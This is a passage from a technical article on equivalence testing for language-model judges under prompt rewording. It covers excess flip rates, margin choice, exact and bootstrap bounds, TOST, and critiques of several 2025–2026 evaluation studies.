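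The shortfall for an item can be at most 6.25 points and never exceeds half of its repeat disagreement. If Weng and colleagues did compare with the majority, their method would understate excess flips more for noisier judges. The error would be negligible for Claude Haiku 4.5, which disagreed with itself on 0.7% of identical pairs. For GPT-5.4-mini, which disagreed with itself on 6.8%, the error could reach 3.4 points, so its reported excess of 1.1% could be as high as 4.5% after correction. GPT-5.6-sol, a larger model, had repeat disagreement of 6.3% and a reported excess of −0.8%. The researchers concluded that it showed no excess flips, but its corrected excess could be above 2%.

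A majority comparison would also help to explain GPT-5.4-mini's negative excess on one of the two collections of records (interval −5.0% to −0.7%). An excess clearly below zero requires some asymmetry, such as a comparison with a majority or rewrites that produce steadier verdicts than the original policy. Weng and colleagues attribute the negative value to greater noise on that collection's shorter and more formulaic records, but greater noise under both policies raises the flip rate and repeat disagreement equally.

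Using six reruns instead of three changed the pooled excess by at most 0.8 points, which suggests that random error is small. Six reruns would not remove this bias, though, because the majority decision across six runs also varies less than the decision from a single run.

Another mismatch in the formal definitions is that they define a flip as if both policies shared the same random draw, but noise as if each run had its own. By these definitions, a judge with a 0.9 chance of "unsafe" under both policies would never flip, but its repeated runs would disagree 18% of the time, so its excess would be −18 points. An outside tester can't make a commercial model reuse its random draws, so the definitions probably don't describe what the researchers measured.

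The remedy is to compare the same kind of decision on both sides. A tester with three original runs can compare each one with the rewrite's result and average the comparisons. If the deployed system itself takes a majority of three runs, the tester should treat that majority as the decision and repeat the whole vote to measure its noise.

### Judges with low repeat agreement

*JudgeSense* does not interpret a judge's result on a task if the judge's repeat agreement on that task is below 0.90. The researchers adopted this rule after a pilot in which a wrongly set parameter lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and the whole effect of rewording seemed to disappear. They reason that when a judge already disagrees with itself, rewording can reduce its agreement by less.

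A simple model gives the expected size of this effect. Suppose a judge with two labels would always give the same decision for the same text, except that a fault reverses its decision at random in a fixed share of runs. If R is the resulting repeat disagreement, the excess shrinks to 1 − 2R times its size without the fault. At a repeat agreement of 0.90, 80% of the excess remains, and at 0.864, 73% remains. The pilot apparently lost far more than that, probably because the noise fell mostly on borderline items, which rewording also tends to flip. Alternatively, the pilot may have been too small to detect the remaining excess.

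The rule removed 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task, six of them from the task of rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Without the rule, the average excess falls from 18.1 to 15.8 points on coherence and rises from 3.4 to 3.9 on choosing the more relevant of two passages. *JudgeSense* acknowledges that the rule makes its largest effect look larger. Part of the reason may be that the excess is calculated by subtracting repeat disagreement, so keeping judges that happened to repeat their answers consistently also favors higher estimates. The paper's overall conclusions are the same with or without the rule.

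The rule also discards informative results. On coherence, Qwen3-14B had a repeat agreement of only 0.780 and an excess of 20.4 points, with an interval from 14.4 to 26.4. Run-to-run noise can't explain that excess, because it has already been subtracted. When repeat agreement is low, only a small excess is hard to interpret. One DeepSeek judge gave the same coherence rating in 63.0% of identical pairs and 62.8% of reworded pairs, an excess of 0.2 points. Its interval runs from −6.0 to 6.2, so this study could not establish equivalence within a few points, but a much larger study might. The judge would then pass a test of wording even though it gives different ratings on identical prompts for more than a third of the summaries.

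Setting a separate limit on repeat disagreement in advance deals with a noisy judge better than a rule about which results to read. A judge over the limit fails because it is noisy, and its excess disagreement under rewording can still be reported like any other judge's.

Missing verdicts can also lower agreement. Claude Sonnet, the judge mentioned earlier that disagreed with itself on more than a fifth of identical prompts, did so on the relevance task, where 24.7% of its responses were refusals and 22.4% were unusable. The simplest treatment is to count "no verdict" as an additional label in every run, original or reworded. Weng and colleagues instead give two figures for Gemini-3-Flash, which often returned output their program could not read. On 245 items with readable original runs, 153 of the 735 rewrites produced no readable verdict. The excess is 7.6% if those are left out and 26.6%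 if each is counted as a flip. Counting them as flips attributes every failure to the rewording, although the original policy caused similar failures on the items the researchers had excluded.

### The same judge inside an agent harness

An agent harness is software that passes work to a model acting as an agent and handles its replies. *JudgeSense* tested Claude Haiku 4.5 through an ordinary programming interface and again through a harness, using the same items and instructions. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over the temperature.

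| Task | Flip rate, direct / harness | Repeat disagreement, direct / harness | Excess, direct / harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.4% / 10.0% | 0.0% / 9.0% | 4.4 / 1.0 points |
| Coherence | 20.8% / 44.0% | 0.2% / 31.6% | 20.6 / 12.4 points |
| Relevance | 7.0% / 20.0% | 1.0% / 17.1% | 5.8 / 2.9 points |
| Preference | 10.4% / 13.1% | 3.5% / 11.9% | 8.1 / 1.2 points |

For the relevance and preference tasks, the excess uses only one of the two orders in which the judge saw the candidates, so it does not exactly equal the difference between the other columns.

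On coherence, the judge changed its rating after a rewording more than twice as often in the harness as through the direct connection. But the excess over repeat disagreement fell from 20.6 points to 12.4, because repeat disagreement rose even more. Anyone who looked only at the excess would wrongly conclude that the harness made the judge more stable. The researchers confirmed that the repeated prompts were byte-identical and that every answer was readable, so the result wasn't caused by differences between prompts or by unreadable answers.

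Random reversals at the same rate on every item probably don't explain the fall in the excess. In the simple model above, a repeat disagreement of 9% on factuality would reduce the excess from 4.4 points to about 3.6, but the measured excess was 1.0. *JudgeSense* suggests that the harness amplifies uncertainty on items that were already borderline, which would fit both the steep fall and the much greater noise on coherence, where neighboring ratings are easy to confuse. Seeing fifty items at once may also have changed how the judge decided each one.

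This evidence comes from one judge, Haiku, the only one available through both routes. Two later Claude models, tested only in the harness, showed the same contrast between tasks, with repeat agreement of 0.970 and 0.990 on factuality but 0.616 and 0.848 on coherence. A bound from the direct connection therefore cannot substitute for one from the harness, and a tester should measure both the excess and the repeat disagreement in the system that will make the decisions.

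### Comparing with a single clean run

Some studies have no repeat runs. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked four judges whether each of 3,822 short passages supported one of two named people or neither. They added noise to the passages in the form of typing errors, informal spelling and missing punctuation, and compared each judge's decision on the altered passage with its own decision on the clean one. They argue that this comparison "factors out" the instability that judges show even on clean text.

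Comparing a judge with itself removes any standing preference for one of the answers, but it does not remove run-to-run noise, because a single clean run is as noisy as any other. If the alterations had no effect, a two-label judge that gives its usual answer with probability 0.9 would still give different answers on the clean and altered runs 18% of the time.

How much run-to-run noise matters depends on the judge. Three of the four ran on the researchers' own machines and always took the most probable token, which removes the main source of noise but not the effects of rounding. The fourth, GPT-5.4, ran through its provider's batch service. At the moderate level of alteration, it flipped on 1.7% of passages when the researchers removed punctuation and capital letters, which altered 16% of the words, and on 2.1% when they combined three kinds of error, which altered 47%. Between the same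 two conditions, the flip rate of Qwen3-8B, one of the local judges, rose from 2.5% to 6.3%. GPT-5.4's rate barely changed, as one would expect if most of its flips were run-to-run noise.

This objection doesn't undermine the main finding for the more fragile judges, because noise alone would produce roughly equal numbers of flips in each direction. With typing errors, Llama-3.1-8B went from "neither" to a named person 240 times and from a named person to "neither" only twice. GPT-5.4's counts were 30 and 24, which noise alone could produce. Ryu and colleagues take the near balance as a sign that the distortion fades in robust judges. They may be right, but a small distortion could also be present among flips that are mostly noise. Running the 3,822 clean passages through GPT-5.4 a second time would show how many of its flips occur without typing errors.

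## Choosing how large a change to tolerate

Suppose a study shows with reasonable confidence that a judge's excess flip rate is below 3.2 points. The judge passes the equivalence test if the margin is 5 points but not if it is 2 points, even though the data are the same. "Equivalent" means only "different by less than the margin", so a reader who rejects the margin has no reason to accept the conclusion.

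The tester has to set the largest tolerable change, because statistics cannot determine it. The tester can base it on the harm a wrong decision would cause, the amount of change the downstream use can absorb, or the size of another effect that the same test is supposed to detect.

### The cost of a wrong decision

If there are two labels and the edit preserves the correct decision, a flip means that one of the two decisions is wrong. Either one could be wrong, so rewording may add an error or remove one. For a judge that always gives the same decision on the same text, an excess flip rate of 3 percentage points adds at most 3 errors per 100 decisions. A cautious tester assumes this worst case and divides the acceptable extra cost per decision by the cost of one error to get the largest excess to tolerate.

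For example, suppose a company's safety judge reviews 10,000 agent actions a month. Missing a harmful action costs $500 on average, blocking a harmless one costs $5, and the company would accept an extra loss of $50,000. If every flip lets a harmful action through, 100 flips reach that limit, so the margin is 1 percentage point. If half the flips let harmful actions through and half block harmless ones, the average flip costs about $250 and the margin is about 2 points. Because the company cannot know the split before the test, it has reason to use the stricter margin or to test each direction separately.

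A small margin may be too large for a rare decision. If a judge marks 1% of records unsafe, rewording could change all those verdicts to "safe" without exceeding a 2-point margin. The calculation also fails for a noisy judge, because excess disagreement of 1 point can accompany a 10-point shift in the chance of each decision. In that case, the tester should work out the consequences from the net change and set a separate margin for that change.

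### What the downstream use can absorb

Often nobody can say how much harm an error does, but the decisions feed into a rule with a known tolerance. Suppose a company deploys an agent only if a judge marks at most 5% of its test records unsafe, and the agent scores 3%. A rewording that raised the rate by more than 2 points would reverse the choice to deploy, so the margin for the net change should be no more than 2 points. If the agent scored 4.9%, the margin would have to be at most 0.1 points, which is too small to be sensible.

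Researchers sometimes look instead at variation that users already accept. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, compared systems that label social-media posts as joy, sadness, anger or fear. They treated a difference as negligible if it was below 2 points of macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives each emotion equal weight. After fixing this margin, they checked it by retraining the same model with different random seeds. The best and worst of three seeds differed by 1.8 points on average for one model and 2.1 for another.

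The seed differences support the margin less than they seem to, because they are for single datasets and the margin applies to an average over eight or ten. Piccolo and colleagues therefore claim only a rough correspondence. If the seeds affect each dataset independently, they would move the average by only 0.6 or 0.7 points, about a third of the margin.

Using a judge's own run-to-run noise as its margin would be a mistake. A judge that disagreed with itself on 20% of identical inputs would get a 20-point margin for rewording, while a steady judge would get almost none.

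### The size of an effect that the test should detect

Auditors often change one fact that should not matter, such as a patient's gender, and count how many decisions change. The count is evidence of bias only if harmless rewording changes fewer decisions. The smaller the bias an auditor wants to detect, the fewer changes from rewording they can tolerate.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how an audit can mislead without this comparison. They tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. The difference is about seven answers, so the first figure, which looks like serious bias on its own, is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

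Assuming the rates of changed answers after a gender swap and after a paraphrase are independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the gap between them is about 3.5 percentage points. An auditor could therefore claim that the gender-swap rate is less than 5 points higher than the paraphrase rate, but not that it is less than 3 points higher. The model changes one answer in seven after a harmless paraphrase, which is a serious fault even if it has nothing to do with gender.

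An auditor can set the margin based on the size of the effect the audit is meant to detect. To attribute an excess of 6 points to gender, the auditor needs to know that a paraphrase contributes much less than 6, perhaps less than 2. A margin of 6 would be too wide, because a model could pass the paraphrase test even if rewording caused nearly all of its apparent gender effect.

The two edits also have to change similar amounts of text. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens changed by a paraphrase from 5% to 60%, the flip rate of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. They therefore had a language model write paraphrases whose share of changed tokens was within half a percentage point of the targeted edit's. If 50 attempts produced no match, they used the closest paraphrase that changed no more text than the targeted edit. An equivalence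 claim also needs to state how much text the edits changed, because a bound for edits to 5% of the text may not hold for edits to 40%.

Yang and colleagues then reexamined MedPerturb, a collection of 100 patient descriptions with three yes-or-no questions about treatment. An earlier analysis had concluded that models were sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests, covering two Llama models, four edits, three questions and five measures of change. After correction for multiple testing, only five showed a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrase. All five involved the smaller model and an edit that added exclamations and words such as "really". They measure that edit's effect on only two questions, so they are not five separate findings.

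Subtracting run-to-run noise would not have been enough. Of the 24 combinations of model, edit and question, 14 showed more change than repeated sampling of the same prompt, but in 12 of those 14 the change was indistinguishable from that caused by a paraphrase. Repeated sampling shows how much change is due to chance, but a paraphrase is needed to estimate how much of the rest might come from altering the text at all.

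The other 115 tests do not establish that gender has no effect. If each edit flips about 10% of answers independently, a gender swap would need to flip about 11 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase to reach significance with 100 descriptions. The probability-based measures are more sensitive, but Yang and colleagues still warn against treating null results as proof of no effect. They add that a real effect is harder to detect when a paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning.

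The method does find bias in a larger dataset. Qwen3-32B classified 4,472 professional biographies from Bias-in-Bios as describing either a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender flipped decisions only 0.7 percentage points more often than a matched paraphrase did, but the difference was significant and its direction was consistent. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40%. Few decisions flipped because the model's odds were rarely close to even.

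With a 2-point margin, this bias would have counted as negligible. That margin might be reasonable for roughly sorting biographies, but an auditor who wants to detect an effect of 0.7 points cannot tolerate 2 points of sensitivity to paraphrase. An auditor who compares flip rates can also miss a bias entirely. If paraphrases flip 14% of decisions evenly in both directions and a gender swap flips 14% in one direction, the flip rates are equal, but the net change is zero for the paraphrases and 14 percentage points for the gender swap.

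### Why related tests do not show equivalence

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and Van Der Schaar, 2025) describes a method that samples many outputs with and without an edit and compares them by similarity of meaning. The null hypothesis is that the edit leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. Rejecting it shows that the edit changed something, but failing to reject it may only mean that the sample was small. The method also reports the size of the effect, which a tester could compare with a margin, but the test doesn't use one.

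With enough samples, a test of this kind will reject its null hypothesis for almost any edit. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then asked about "R.A. Fisher". Over 168,700 runs of each question, the model answered "yes" 87.0% of the time to the first and 94.8% of the time to the second (p-value close to zero). The second question appears in the paper with two different wordings, one of which asks whether he was "a great man", so the added periods may not account for the whole shift.

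The example also shows that a margin makes sense only when the quantity it applies to is named. A 7.8-point shift in the probability of "yes" would fail a 5-point margin on the net change but pass a 2-point margin on the excess flip rate, because with two labels the shift produces an excess of only 0.6 points.

Acharyya and colleagues respond by widening the null hypothesis. The user supplies a set of rewordings that should make no difference, and the tester samples some of them to estimate the range of "yes" probabilities they produce. The null hypothesis is that the new question's probability lies within this range. The test rejects it if the new question's estimated probability is further than a chosen distance from the nearest estimate for a rewording. Rejection means that the new question changes the answer more than irrelevant rewording does. Yang and colleagues make a similar comparison,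 but this test concerns a single question and uses the range of rewordings instead of an average.

The wider null hypothesis prevents false alarms about trivial edits, but the test still treats wordings as equivalent unless the evidence shows otherwise. It also doesn't check whether the range is too wide. If harmless rewordings move a model's chance of approving an application anywhere from 30% to 90%, a new wording that gives 35% will pass. The more a model's decisions vary under harmless rewording, the more easily new wordings pass. An equivalence test would require evidence that the range is narrower than a chosen margin.

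### Assuming the noise instead of measuring it

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, gave 11 models short cases in ten fields, including hiring, lending and criminal justice. They swapped names, credentials or the framing of a statistic, and tested whether more than 5% of decisions flipped. They took the 5% from 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, and used it as the noise level for every model and field.

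Noise varies too much between models for a single 5% allowance. Among the judges that Weng and colleagues tested, one disagreed with itself on 0.7% of identical inputs and another on 6.8%. With a 5% allowance, up to 4.3 points of excess flips would go unnoticed in the first judge, and 1.8 points of noise would be mistaken for bias in the second. Basu and Chakraborty found that Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 1.3% of its decisions even when they made deliberate swaps, so its noise can hardly be 5%.

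The threshold also resembles an equivalence margin but does not function as one. Basu and Chakraborty pooled the models, found that name swaps flipped at most 4.7% of decisions in any field, and inferred that safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective. But a rate below 5% in a sample does not show that the true rate is below 5%. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped on 4% of about 100 such swaps, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9%.

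They do propose a second check that measures a baseline for each case, using 20 random word substitutions. A case counts as a win if the deliberate swap flips the decision and at least one random substitution does not, and a win rate above 55% is meant to confirm the bias. Under this formula, the win rate can never exceed the flip rate, and the highest flip rate in any field was 22.6%, so no result in the study could have passed. Repeating each original case once would have been simpler. It would have added about 3,300 runs to the 6,600 in the main comparison and measured each model's own noise level.

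### Margins in use

| Study | What the margin limits | Margin | When the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JudgeSense* | Excess flip rate | 2 points | After the first results |
| Weng and colleagues | Excess flip rate | 5 points | Before the study, in a registered plan |
| Piccolo and colleagues | Difference in macro-F1 | 2 points | After seeing average scores, before testing differences |

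The first two margins are on the same scale. For a judge that never varies on identical text, the 2-point margin allows rewording to change one decision in 50, and the 5-point margin allows one in 20. For a noisy judge with two labels, the 5-point margin allows a typical shift of about 22 points in the probability of either label. Registering the plan prevented Weng and colleagues from fitting the 5-point margin to their results, but it does not make 5 points a small change. The 2-point margin in *JudgeSense* is stricter, but readers have to trust that the first results did not influence it.

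The same number can set different limits even within one study. Piccolo and colleagues also apply their 2-point limit to the effect of prompt wording, but there they apply it to the standard deviation across four versions of the prompt. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst of four versions would typically be about 4 points apart. One small model, Strands Decider 2B, narrowly missed even this looser limit, with an upper bound of 2.04.

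Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, used equivalence tests to compare models with one another. Forty-seven people rated how faithfully ten models' answers matched expert answers. Eight of the models had average deviations between 77.6% and 80.5%. All 28 pairs of these eight were equivalent with a margin of 5 points, and 24 were equivalent with a margin of 3. A 5-point margin is a fifth of one step on the raters' five-point scale.

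Aledhari and colleagues say they set the 5-point margin in advance. However, they grouped these eight models because their scores were close, and no two differed by more than 2.9 points. The 5-point test was therefore easier to pass than it would have been for pairs chosen before anyone saw the scores.

### Reporting the smallest margin that the data support

A tester can also report the smallest margin at which the data would establish equivalence. For the excess flip rate, this margin is the one-sided upper bound. For TOST, it is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% confidence interval.

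Piccolo and colleagues did this when they compared general systems with models trained on each dataset. One general system, Jev, scored 0.9 points lower on average, with a 90% interval from −4.0 to +0.7. The test was inconclusive at their 2-point margin, but the smallest supported margin was 4.0 points, so a reader who could accept a 5-point loss can conclude that Jev probably meets that standard. The smallest supported margin depends on which test sets are included. Leaving out two that contained only one and two examples of fear reduced it from 3.9–4.9 points to 2.4–3.2 for the three leading systems.

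*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) gives a much tighter example. The experiment altered a language model's internal computation in some runs and asked the model whether anything had changed. The score was the chance of correctly ranking an altered run above an unaltered one, where 50% is guessing. Over 11,216 pairs of runs from two models, the score was about 50.07%. The smallest margin the data supported was 0.11 percentage points at the 5% error rate and 0.125 at the 1% rate, so a tester has to state the error rate along with the margin.

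Ferrara then argues separately that an advantage this small does not matter, because it would rank only about one extra pair in a thousand correctly and no monitoring system could use that. This argument from downstream use is convincing because the number is so small. A smallest margin of 3 points would have needed a much more careful argument. The margin also covers only sampling error, not the choice of how to score unreadable answers. Counting those answers as reports of no change, instead of dropping them, moved a related measure by 32 times its original value.

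The smallest supported margin depends on the size of the study as well as on the model. A study with few items will produce a large margin even if the model ignores wording completely. The statement that the excess is below 3.8 points has the same error rate whatever margin a reader prefers, so publishing it does no harm, but it does not replace a margin fixed in advance. The tester should report whether the judge met that margin and publish the bound for readers whose uses call for a different one.

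## Computing and reading the one-sided bound

After fixing the margin and running the items, the tester computes an upper bound and compares it with the margin. The right calculation depends on whether the model repeats its decisions on identical text, and on whether the claim is about individual decisions or an overall rate. All three calculations here assume that the items are independent.

### Decisions that never vary on identical text

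If a model always gives the same decision for the same input, its repeat disagreement is zero, so its excess flip rate equals its flip rate. The tester then needs only the number of items and the number of flips.

Suppose a tester rewords 300 items and sees no flips. The true flip rate may still be above zero, because a sample of 300 can easily miss a rare event. If the true rate were 0.5%, a study of this size would find no flips 22% of the time. At a true rate of 1% this would happen 4.9% of the time, and at 2% only 0.2% of the time. The upper bound U is the rate at which a result this good would occur exactly 5% of the time:

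(1 − U)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

The same reasoning works when some decisions flip. U is then the flip rate at which x or fewer flips in n items would occur 5% of the time. Statisticians call it the exact binomial bound or the Clopper-Pearson bound, and the spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.95, x + 1, n − x) returns it.

| Flips in 300 items | Observed rate | One-sided 95% upper bound |
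|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

With a 2-point margin, the model passes if it flips on at most one item. Two flips give a bound of 2.1%, although the observed rate is 0.7%.

When there are no flips, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of items. This rule of three works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. No flips in 300 items gives a bound of 1%, and no flips in 1,000 gives 0.3%.

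A bootstrap fails when the data contain no flips. It estimates sampling error by repeatedly drawing 300 items at random from the original 300, with replacement, so some items repeat and others are left out. It calculates the flip rate for each of thousands of these samples and uses the 95th percentile as the bound. If no original item flipped, every new sample has a flip rate of 0%, so the bound is always 0%. A tester could run five items, see no flips and claim equivalence at any margin, even though the exact bound for five items is 45%.

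The bootstrap is also too optimistic when there are only a few flips. For three flips in 300 items, it gives an upper bound of 2.0% instead of the exact 2.6%. In *JudgeSense*, Qwen3.7-flash repeated every decision on identical prompts when choosing the better of two responses. Its published excess of 1.5 points corresponds to 2 flips in 130 items, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 0 to 3.8 points. The top of a two-sided 95% interval is a one-sided 97.5% bound, and the exact bound at that level, calculated from the flip count, is 5.4 points. With a 5-point margin, the judge would pass using the bootstrap bound but fail using the exact one.

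The exact calculation gives an unnecessarily loose bound when decisions are noisy. The upper bound on the excess is still valid, because the excess can't be larger than the flip rate, but it attributes all the noise to the wording. A judge whose decisions differ on 7% of identical pairs will rarely get a bound below 7%, even if rewording has no effect. When items are not independent, the calculated bound is too low, which is the more dangerous error. Ten rewordings each of 30 cases make 300 pairs, but they may carry little more information than 30 independent pairs, for which the bound with no flips is 9.5%.

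### Noisy decisions

For a noisy model, the tester first computes one excess value per item, as the share of disagreements across the two wordings minus the average share within each wording. The inputs are the mean of these values, their standard deviation (how widely they spread) and the number of items. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items, and the bound is

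U = mean + 1.645 × standard error

The factor 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, which has 95% of its values below that many standard deviations above the mean.

Suppose a tester runs a judge twice on each of two wordings of 500 items. On 18 items, each wording gives the same decision both times but the two wordings disagree, which scores 1. On 24 items, the two runs disagree within each wording, which scores −½. The other 458 items score 0. The mean is (18 − 12)/500, or 1.2 points. The standard deviation is about 22 points, so the standard error is about 1.0. The bound is 1.2 + 1.645 × 1.0, or about 2.8 points. The judge therefore passes with a 5-point margin but fails with a 2-point margin, even though its estimated excess is below 2.

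A bootstrap gives nearly the same answer here if it resamples whole items, keeping all four runs of each item together. A borderline item is likely to be erratic in every run, so resampling single runs would treat related results as independent evidence.

Both methods become unreliable when few items score anything other than 0. If every item scores 0, the standard error and the bound are both 0. The tester can instead apply the exact calculation to the items that reversed cleanly. Only those items raise the mean, so an upper bound on their share is also an upper bound on the excess. If none of 300 items reverses cleanly, this gives 1.0%, as before. The exact calculation gives a much looser bound when there are many reversals. For the 18 in 500, it gives 5.3 points, compared with 2.8 from the standard error.

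Neither method corrects a biased estimate. If the tester compares runs in a way that lowers the estimate, the bound also falls and the judge passes too easily. Weng and colleagues may have made such a comparison when they calculated an excess of −2.9% for GPT-5.4-mini on one collection of records.

### The net change

A claim about an overall rate, such as the share of records that a judge calls unsafe, needs TOST. The inputs are the number of items n, the number of flips in one direction b, and the number in the other direction c. The net change and its standard error are

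D = (b − c)/n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose that, of 1,000 records, 30 go from safe to unsafe after a rewording and 24 go from unsafe to safe. The net change is 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.73 points. The 90% interval is 0.6 ± 1.645 × 0.73, or about −0.6 to 1.8 points. It lies inside a margin of 2 points either way, so the two overall rates are equivalent within that margin. The tests give p = 0.0002 against the lower margin and p = 0.028 against the upper margin.

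We use a 90% interval even though the error rate is 5%. If the true change were exactly at the upper margin, only the upper test could wrongly pass it, which would happen 5% of the time. A 95% interval would correspond to an error rate of 2.5% and would run from −0.8 to just over 2.0, so this judge would narrowly fail the stricter test.

A judge can pass this test even when many individual decisions change, as 54 (5.4%) did here. If the judge always repeats itself on identical text, the exact upper bound on its flip rate is 6.7%. The same data would then establish equivalence within 2 points for the overall rate but not within 5 points for individual decisions.

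A common error is to compare the two overall rates as if they came from different records. If the judge calls about 30% of records unsafe, that calculation gives a standard error of about 2.0 points and an interval from −2.8 to 4.0, which is too wide to be conclusive. The paired formula gives a narrower interval because most records receive the same decision under both wordings. A small number of flips is again a problem, however, and with no flips at all the paired interval has zero width. The tester should then use the exact bound on the flip rate, since the net change cannot exceed the share of decisions that flipped.

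### What 95% confidence means

If many testers studied the same model, each with a new random sample of items and edits from the same population, and each computed a one-sided 95% bound, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true excess. This is guaranteed for the exact bound and approximately true in large samples for the other two methods.

The 95% confidence level describes the method, not any single result. A tester who gets a bound of 2.8 points can't conclude that this judge's excess has a 95% probability of being below 2.8, because that probability also depends on how common sensitive judges are. Suppose a company tests 100 judges, of which 90 have an excess exactly at the margin and 10 have none. About 4 or 5 of the 90 will pass by chance. If each of the 10 good judges has an 80% chance of passing, about 8 of them will pass. More than a third of the judges that pass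 should therefore have failed, even though each test had a 5% error rate.

The 95% confidence level also doesn't mean that 95% of decisions are stable or that 95% of rewordings are harmless. The bound limits the average flip rate, and the flips can all come from one kind of case. If appeals make up 5% of a model's cases, and a fifth of them flip while no other cases do, the overall flip rate is only 1%, but each appeal has a one in five chance of a different decision when it is reworded.

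The confidence level also accounts only for sampling error. It does not account for edits that changed the meaning, a biased baseline, cases unlike those in the sample, or a wording that someone found by searching for one that flips the decision.

### Possible readings of a result

To tell an inconclusive study from a bad result, the tester also needs a lower bound on the excess. For a noisy model, this is the mean minus 1.645 standard errors. Comparing the two bounds with the margin gives the possible readings:

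- **Within the margin:** the upper bound is below the margin.
- **Beyond the margin:** the lower bound is above the margin.
- **Undecided:** the margin lies between the two bounds.
- **Detectably different yet within the margin:** the upper bound is below the margin and the lower bound is above zero.

Four results from *JudgeSense* illustrate them. The paper reports a loss of agreement as a negative number, so the signs here are reversed. It uses two-sided 95% intervals, which makes the comparison slightly stricter than a one-sided 95% test.

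| Judge and task | Excess, points [95% interval] | With a 2-point margin | With a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, relevance | −0.8 [−2.2, 0.4] | Within | Within |
| Gemini-3.7-flash, factuality | 1.6 [0.4, 3.2] | Undecided | Detectably different yet within |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, coherence | 5.4 [−0.8, 11.6] | Undecided | Undecided |
| Llama3-8B, coherence | 33.2 [27.2, 39.2] | Beyond | Beyond |

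A significance test would not help someone choose a judge. It would separate the second and fourth judges, whose intervals exclude zero, from the other two. Gemini-3.7-flash has a small effect that the study measured precisely, while DeepSeek-V4-flash's effect could be zero or more than 11 points.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, give an example of differences that are detectable yet within the margin. They compared languages instead of rewordings, using logic puzzles they generated in English and Korean, and set a margin of 10 percentage points on the accuracy difference before the study. On eight kinds of puzzle whose solution does not depend on the language, the differences for 12 models ranged from 2.7 points in favor of Korean to 5.0 in favor of English, and all 12 passed TOST.

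For three kinds of puzzle, each English item had an exact Korean counterpart, giving 900 pairs per model. All 12 models passed the equivalence test again. On the same pairs, a conventional test for paired answers found a significant difference for four models. The largest difference was 4.8 points, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Choi and colleagues call the four models "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

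The second half of that description is better supported than the first, because the researchers corrected the equivalence tests for the number of models but not the tests that found differences. The smallest of those four p-values is 0.01, so none would remain significant after the same correction for 12 models.

The 10-point margin is also wide. Llama-4-Maverick solved only about a fifth of the puzzles, so a drop of that size would mean losing about half of its correct answers. The 90% interval for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the paired puzzles, calculated from the published p-values, reaches about 7.8 points, so the test would be inconclusive for that model with a 5-point margin. Because accuracy is an overall rate, a model could also solve quite different puzzles in the two languages and still pass.

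### Equivalence tests under paraphrase

*GENIE* (2026) applies two one-sided tests to paraphrases, but it tests scores rather than decisions. It introduces a measure of how novel a story is relative to a collection of other stories, based on six features such as plot and setting. A measure of content should not change with phrasing, so the researchers had a model paraphrase each of 100 stories three times and compared the scores within the 300 pairs.

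The researchers set the margin for each feature at 0.2 times the standard deviation of the original scores. They then resampled the pairs 10,000 times and tested the average change against the margin on each side. Because there were six features, they required p-values below 0.008 instead of 0.05. The average change was within the margin on all six.

This result applies to the average change, and scores for individual stories were much less stable. The average change under paraphrase was about 0.01, but the standard deviation of the changes was about 0.10, nearly as large as the 0.12 found when the researchers rewrote a story to change its main character. Some of the variation under paraphrase is probably run-to-run noise, since the model that scored the stories ran at a temperature of 0.7. Comparing two particular stories would require a bound on the typical size of a change, which this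 test doesn't provide. The tests also treated three paraphrases of the same story as independent, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

The researchers ran the same test on several older measures. One of them, the compression ratio, measures how much a new story repeats the wording of the collection. It passed as equivalent under paraphrase even though its effect size was 1.25, which is very large by the usual conventions. Both results can be right because they compare the change with different quantities. The effect size appears to divide the average change by the spread of the changes, while the equivalence margin depends on the spread of the original scores. If paraphrasing shifts every story's score by nearly the same small amount, the effect size is large, but the shift may still be small compared with the differences between stories.

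The difference in compression ratio is therefore probably also detectable but within the margin. With 300 pairs, an average change of 1.25 standard deviations would be highly significant. *GENIE* nevertheless says its equivalence test is meant to show that "no significant difference can be observed", which the test does not show. A margin based on the spread of scores also makes it easier for measures with widely varying scores to pass, whether or not that variation is useful. A margin in the units of the score, justified by what a user could tolerate, would avoid this.

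### Reading published intervals against a margin

A reader can often do an equivalence test on a study that did not include one. The published two-sided 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors above the estimate. Multiplying that distance by 1.645/1.96, or 0.84, and adding the result to the estimate gives an approximate one-sided 95% upper bound.

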